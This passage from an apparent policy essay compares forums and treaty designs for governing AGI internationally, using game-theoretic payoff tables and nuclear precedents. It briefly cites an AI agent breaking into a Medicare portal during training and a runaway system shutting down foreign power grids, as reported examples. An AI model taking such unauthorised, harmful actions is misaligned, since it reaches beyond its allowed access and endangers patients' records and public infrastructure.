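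The smallest group, the United States and China, may matter most. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two countries were due to hold the next exchange by November. China's statement called the superintelligence dialogue simply an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

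In the runaway-system example, in which software from a company near Shanghai shuts down power grids abroad, an incident channel would let American officials ask within minutes whether the Chinese government had ordered the attack. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

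Earlier talks between the two countries led Presidents Biden and Xi to agree in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That agreement was a statement rather than a treaty, and neither side can verify that the other complies. No other country takes part in the new dialogue, though others would be affected by any limits it set.

### The Council of Europe's convention

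The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty on AI. Its 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Japan, Australia, Argentina and Mexico (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The United States signed in September 2024 under Biden, but a signature alone doesn't bind it to the treaty's rules.

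The Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty requires parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its rules apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply these rules or address the same risks in other ways. Parties report to a joint conference, which can discuss problems but can't impose fines.

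The treaty does not cover many of the dangers AGI poses between states. It excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal while the company was training an experimental model. Even if the United States had ratified the treaty, it could have argued that the research exclusion covered the training run. Australia would have had to reply that the exception applied because an agent operating on the internet could have reached patients' records.

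Nigeria, India and Indonesia did not take part in negotiating the treaty. Countries that did not negotiate it can join only by invitation, once it is in force and if every party agrees. The treaty is therefore binding but not universal, unlike the UN Dialogue, which is open to all states but does not bind them.

| Forum | Who has a seat or vote | Main product by late 2026 | Does it bind states? |
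|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, one vote each | Resolution 79/325 | No, except on the UN's own affairs |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | First report | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All states and outside groups; no votes on rules | Co-chairs' summary | No |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | One meeting on frontier AI risks | It could, but has decided nothing |
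| WAICO | 38 founding signatories | Founding agreement | Only members, once in force |
| Finland–Norway call | 22 leaders at launch | Joint appeal | No |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Declaration on supply chains | No |
| G7 | Seven states; guests without a vote | Declarations | No |
| US–China dialogue | Two states | Plan for talks and an incident channel | No limits on AI announced |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, and the EU if it joins | Treaty on AI and human rights | Only parties, once in force |

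### An inspection agency

People who want a new agency for AGI often have the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in mind. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Most states have since agreed by treaty to declare their nuclear material. Its inspectors count and seal the material, install cameras and take samples. If any is missing, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council.

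Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, an AI agency would count advanced chips and check what large data centres do with them. Nuclear inspectors can detect enriched uranium from particles picked up on a cotton swab, but chips also have ordinary uses, so AI inspectors would need to see what the chips are computing, and developers would fear that this could expose their secrets.

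The IAEA's history also shows that inspectors can miss a weapons programme when they visit only declared sites. Iraq hid one from them in the 1980s, partly at a complex they regularly visited, and they discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. States agreed on stronger inspection rules in 1997, but each state may decide whether to accept them.

For a country that wants equal treatment, the bigger problem is that some countries could escape inspection. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors. If the United States and China got the same terms for AI, the agency would inspect Brazil and India but not the countries that produce nearly all frontier models. The nuclear exemption at least reflected weapons that already existed, but nobody yet has a system that everyone recognises as AGI, so there is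 still time to write the same rule for every country.

The IAEA has a more promising way of giving countries a voice. Every member has one vote in its general conference, which approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 board members. The outgoing board chooses the other 13, mostly countries with the most advanced nuclear technology. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for the United States and China without giving them control of the board.

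### A framework convention

Erdoğan's UN convention could be a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and procedures, then add protocols with specific duties. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, required little more than research and cooperation. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on the chemicals that were destroying ozone, and every UN member eventually joined.

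The protocol has a voting rule that would be useful for AI. If consensus fails, parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, as long as that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The new limits also bind states that voted against them. An AI protocol could limit the computing power used in training runs and lower that limit by the same kind of vote as developers learn to do more with less. Inspectors would measure computation, so states could avoid arguing over what counts as AGI.

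The climate convention of 1992 followed the same design and achieved much less. Its first protocol, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Protecting the ozone layer was easier because a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it, and they soon had substitutes to sell. AI also has few leading developers, but they have no substitute for a more capable model. A framework convention on AI might therefore quickly produce duties to report incidents and share test results, but limits on training might take many more years.

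### A network of existing institutions

The least ambitious design divides the work among existing institutions. The International Telecommunication Union would write technical standards, the World Health Organization would deal with medical AI, and national testing bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute would compare results. EJIL: Talk! describes the Dialogue as a space that could connect different approaches without replacing them. No state would have to ratify a new treaty, and each institution knows its own field.

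The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, shows how well a small network can work. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, even though they aren't legally binding. A country that doesn't follow them may be put on a public list, and foreign banks then treat customers from that country with suspicion. An AI network could similarly name countries that let unsafe developers operate, and cloud companies could refuse to serve those developers.

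Most of the countries the task force judges had no vote on its standards, which makes it effective but also makes poorer countries resent it. A network would also have trouble with AGI in particular. A health agency can assess an AI doctor, but no existing institution is responsible for assessing whether a general system might escape human control.

A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, compares four models for an AI organisation and favours one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. The International Labour Organization goes further and has given employers and workers votes alongside governments since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to its conference, two from the government and one each from employers and workers. An AI body could give similar votes to developers and to the people whose work or data they affect, though it would be hard to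 defend giving OpenAI a vote in a body meant to supervise it.

### Equal voice against speed

The UN is most often criticized for being slow. The second Dialogue will meet about ten months after the first, and by then AI agents could handle tasks roughly three to six times as long if progress continues at the rate the panel found. At the first Dialogue, the president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, said that countries and companies needn't wait for all 193 members to agree before protecting children (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

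Smaller groups can move faster. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the UN's disarmament conference, where any member can block a decision. They signed a treaty 14 months later, and more than 160 states have joined it, though not the United States, Russia or China. A landmine ban can save many lives without them, because most mined countries could clear their own land and stop laying mines. But a ban on dangerous training runs would achieve little without the United States and China, since it would bind almost nobody who could carry one out.

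Size is therefore a smaller obstacle than it seems. The UN set up its panel, chose 40 members and published a report within 11 months of the resolution. But it can't make the US government accept a limit, and neither can a coalition of 22 leaders. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, but urgency alone won't get the US to accept a limit.

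Equal voice matters more for some rules than for others. The United States and China could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, and Barbados would be safer even without a vote. It would have much more reason to object if the two also decided which countries could buy chips or what share of AI's income poorer countries should receive. One practical option is to let the leading states negotiate technical safety limits among themselves, but require a wider body to approve any limit that restricts other countries. That body could vote under the Montreal rule, which would prevent either rich or poor countries from outvoting the other group.

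Such an arrangement would answer Pakistan's complaint only if the wider body approved restrictions before they took effect. Export controls can take effect as soon as one government issues them, as the June directive on Anthropic's models did, while a vote among 193 states could take a year. To act in an emergency, the leading states could impose a temporary limit that would lapse unless the wider body approved it within, say, six months.

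## Why leading states would agree to share

The United States and China can each refuse any of these arrangements. Supporters of sharing therefore have to show both governments, as well as middle powers, that each would do better inside an agreement than outside it.

### When a state gains by joining

Suppose a government compares every outcome with a race in which nobody has agreed to anything. It gains by joining an agreement if:

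B + D − C > V

B is the value of the benefits a state receives, D is the harm it avoids because the agreement makes disaster less likely, and C is what it gives up, including anything it pays to others. V is what it would get by staying out. For the United States or China, V is roughly zero, because if either stayed out, the agreement would collapse and the race would continue. For a middle power, V might be above zero, since the others would probably go ahead without it and make it safer while it gave up nothing.

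The numbers below are invented.

| Case | B | D | C | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 10 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 0 | Refuse |
| Leading state with a transfer of 15 | 25 | 30 | 50 | 5 | 0 | Join |
| Middle power | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 18 | Refuse |
| Middle power with a transfer of 4 | 9 | 20 | 10 | 19 | 18 | Join |
| Middle power threatened with exclusion | 5 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 12 | Join |

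In the last row, members threaten to stop selling chips and models to the middle power, which would leave it 12 worse off. It thinks there is a 50% chance they would carry out the threat, so staying out is worth 6 less. The threat would fail if the middle power thought the chance was below 25%.

The transfer in the second row goes from the followers to the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests offering such concessions to a leader that finds an equal agreement unattractive. This is a problem for equitable governance, because the United States might sign only an agreement that gives it more than an equal share.

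The paper also finds that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may still gain by joining. In a simplified version, an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 times the value of victory. The leader should join unless victory is worth more than about 1.8 times as much as the agreement. If the risk is only 5%, the threshold falls to about 1.3.

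The decision therefore depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Trump has called AI risks a hoax and might put D at zero. The leading state in the table would then need a transfer of more than 40.

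A government may also overestimate what it gains by refusing to sign an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that each choose whether to pause or advance. A government that cares only about winning does best if it advances while its rival pauses. But if it refuses to sign, its rival advances too, and the two race. It can advance alone only by signing and then cheating, so an agreement needs good inspectors as well as good terms.

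### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main precedent for such a bargain. It opened for signature in 1968 and has 191 parties. Most of them promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

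The IAEA delivers peaceful nuclear technology on a modest scale. Its members set a target of €96 million for its technical cooperation fund in 2024, or about €640,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries it helps. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their full share that year and 50 paid nothing. The G-77 and China (2026) told the agency's board that the fund collected 99.6% of what it was due in 2025. They welcomed work on cancer treatment and pest control, but complained that new resources had fallen while more countries needed help. The Non-Aligned Movement (2026), in its statement on peaceful uses, also objected to "undue restrictions" on exports of nuclear technology to developing countries.

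Disarmament is the larger grievance. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The number fell mostly because the United States and Russia scrapped Cold War weapons. SIPRI expects the total to start rising again, and all nine nuclear-armed states were modernising their arsenals in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

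In May 2026 the NPT's parties failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row, which the conference president called "disastrous for this regime" (Arms Control Today, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). The final attempt at agreement broke down over Iran. Negotiators had already dropped criticism of arsenal modernisation and a reference to replacing New START (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

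Many states call the bargain unequal because their promise was precise and inspectors check it, while Article VI has no deadline. Pandey (2026) writes in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'* that the states without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side. They also gave up leverage in 1995, when the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) says that the extension didn't entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons forever. But each of the five can veto any amendment, so the others can't add a deadline without their consent.

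Countries that stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sometimes benefited too. India tested nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, yet in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their restrictions on nuclear trade. A threat to exclude countries from AI would similarly be less effective if the United States made exceptions for useful partners.

The treaty has still achieved a lot. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Access to peaceful nuclear technology was probably a minor reason for this, though. Germany and Japan had American protection, and many other governments mainly wanted their neighbours to stay unarmed. D mattered more than B in the inequality, so cheap access to AI may persuade few governments unless the agreement also makes them safer.

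The NPT is also a poor precedent for limiting the leading states, because the nuclear powers kept their weapons under it. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

### Benefits as a reward for accepting limits

Dennis and colleagues suggest making access to AI's benefits conditional on following safety rules. Indonesia, for example, might receive subsidised cloud time and access to a frontier model for as long as it let inspectors into its large data centres. Money could be offered on the same condition.

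Other proposals also rely on exclusion. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan for an international organisation that would certify states that enforce its standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members deny advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping would apply to both plans unless countries that met the standards could count on being admitted.

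Sharing could also slow the race between the leading states. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors that deploy AGI as fast as they can, even though they expect to end up worse off, because whoever comes second gets almost nothing. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, requiring the winner to give the loser 40 would leave them with 60 and 40. The gap would shrink from 100 to 20, so each side would have less reason to skip safety tests.

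The kind of benefit shared matters. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving technology to a lagging state could bring it close enough to the leader to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Governments might also start dangerous projects in the hope of being paid to stop.

A more basic objection is that a donor often can't take a benefit back. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor. A country that had received model weights or trained engineers could likewise keep them after breaking its promises.

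Donors can withdraw cloud time, model access or yearly payments, which makes these better rewards for good behaviour. But the recipient then depends on the donor, and Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that had planned around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if they stopped. An independent body could reduce the risk to both sides by holding money in advance and paying it out when inspectors confirmed that the recipient had complied.

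### What countries without frontier models can bargain with

Countries without frontier models control several things that the leaders want. The times below are rough estimates.

| Leverage | Examples of holders | How quickly it could be used | How quickly a leader could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands, Japan | Days for new sales, but installed machines keep running | Five to ten years or more |
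| Critical minerals | Congo, Chile, Indonesia | Weeks or months, once stocks run down | Months if a substitute exists; often a decade for a new mine |
| Energy | United Arab Emirates, Canada | One to five years, while data centres go up | Two to five years |
| Markets | European Union, India | Days to block a service; months to pass a law | Slowly, while developers need the income |
| Data | India, Britain | Months, and only for new data | Quickly, unless the data are rare |
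| Votes | Every UN member | At the next session | Never, but a leader can ignore votes that don't bind it |

Chipmaking equipment is the strongest of these but the hardest to use against the United States. The best machines from the Dutch company ASML contain a light source made in San Diego, so the United States could stop ASML from building them. China has more reason to look for a replacement. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of such a machine and that the government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028.

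China, which refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, is the clearest recent case of a state linking minerals to AI. In October 2025 it announced that it would decide case by case whether to let foreigners use its rare earths to make advanced chips or to conduct AI research with possible military uses. A month later it suspended the rules for a year as part of a trade truce, in which the United States suspended a new rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Mineral leverage can therefore work within weeks, but Congo and Chile would find it harder to use because they export much of their output for others to process.

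In August 2025, the EU told the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, as part of a trade deal that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Europe was trying to avoid higher tariffs, but it could attach other conditions to such purchases, such as guaranteed access to models. India's market gives it similar leverage, and Wiaterek and Snoeij see India as a possible champion for countries with less to offer.

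States gain more influence by offering energy than by threatening to withhold it. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a five-gigawatt AI campus built with American companies, and in November the US government approved exports of advanced chips to an Emirati company. Data gives states less leverage because developers already have most of the public internet. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that developers pay royalties for training on copyrighted works, which would raise money but wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI.

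A coalition could exert much more pressure than any of these countries alone. If the Netherlands, Japan, India and the EU made the same demand, a leading state couldn't easily play them off against one another. Each would still risk retaliation and could be tempted by a separate deal. They would also have to act early, because a country with AGI might need fewer foreign customers and find substitutes for imported materials faster.

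### Why a promise might not survive AGI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible if others believe that whoever made it will carry it out. A state that promises to share AGI's income has good reasons to keep its word while it needs foreign chips, customers and allies. If AGI removes those needs, the state could stop paying, and perhaps nobody could make it resume. Other governments can foresee this, so they may refuse the bargain even if the promise is sincere.

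In the earlier table, the middle power joins after a transfer of 4 raises its benefits to 9. If it believes there is only a one-in-three chance that the leader will pay after reaching AGI, it values those benefits at 3 and refuses to join. The leader would have to promise three times as much or pay earlier.

Ukraine had a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for a promise from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the warheads, but its experience has probably made other governments less willing to give up a source of power for a promise.

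*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would be better off cooperating on superintelligence than racing to build it, but doubts that any realistic commitment can change governments' incentives when they think their survival is at stake. The paper's hope is that each government will see the race itself as the greater danger. Each would then keep its commitment as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and the main task would be to let each side see what the other was doing.

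### Ways to make the promise last

Governments could agree early, while each still fears losing the race to AGI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that their incentives may depend heavily on the gap between the leading state and the next one. A small or uncertain gap makes both more willing to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims before anyone knew what the continent was worth, and it is still in force. But nobody has yet found anything there worth breaking it for. Like the seabed rules, it therefore gives little reason to think an early agreement would survive once the stakes become very high.

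Verification would make cheating less attractive. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a government, a contested race is worth 4 and an unanswered breakout is worth 20. If inspectors catch cheating in time with probability q, its rival responds and the race resumes, so cheating is worth:

4q + 20(1 − q)

The expected payoff from a breakout is less than 10 if inspectors catch more than 62.5% of attempts. If AGI raises the value of a successful breakout to 100, they have to catch more than 93.75% to keep the expected payoff below 10. An inspection system that is good enough in 2027 could therefore be too weak to deter a breakout a few years later.

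Inspectors would mainly look for undeclared computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates confining AI chips to dedicated data centres, where electricity use would reveal more about what the chips are doing, as highly feasible within one to two years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes checking building designs for hidden rooms, but warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many small sites. Whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still expose training hidden in this way.

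Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as the IAEA's. The United States and Russia came fairly close with New START, which allowed each to inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that verification may slow the race during research but make the final stage, when one side could suddenly break out, less stable.

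Staged transfers limit what either side can lose at once. If a leader hands over chips or money in ten equal parts, and the recipient accepts new limits before each one, neither risks much more than a tenth of the bargain at a time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked partly this way, because Iran got relief from major sanctions only after the IAEA confirmed that it had cut back its nuclear programme. The United States still left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Stages also can't protect the last step, because once a leader has AGI and needs nothing more from the other states, they have no further stage to withhold.

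A leading state could also write its promise into domestic law, so that breaking it would require a public fight at home. Congress might dedicate a tax on AI companies to an international fund, for example. But a later Congress can repeal a tax or let it lapse, as happened to the seabed tax in 1990. Presidents can also disregard such laws. In 2019 Congress required 120 days' notice before the United States moved to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over its members. The Trump administration announced the withdrawal in May 2020 without that notice, arguing that the requirement was unconstitutional.

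AI might eventually provide a stronger guarantee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers AI agents that carry out commitments automatically. Such a system might release a government's promised payments each month without asking for its approval. States would have to trust whoever built and maintained the system. Automatic enforcement could also make threats more dangerous, because a government that handed a threat to a machine might be unable to call it off.
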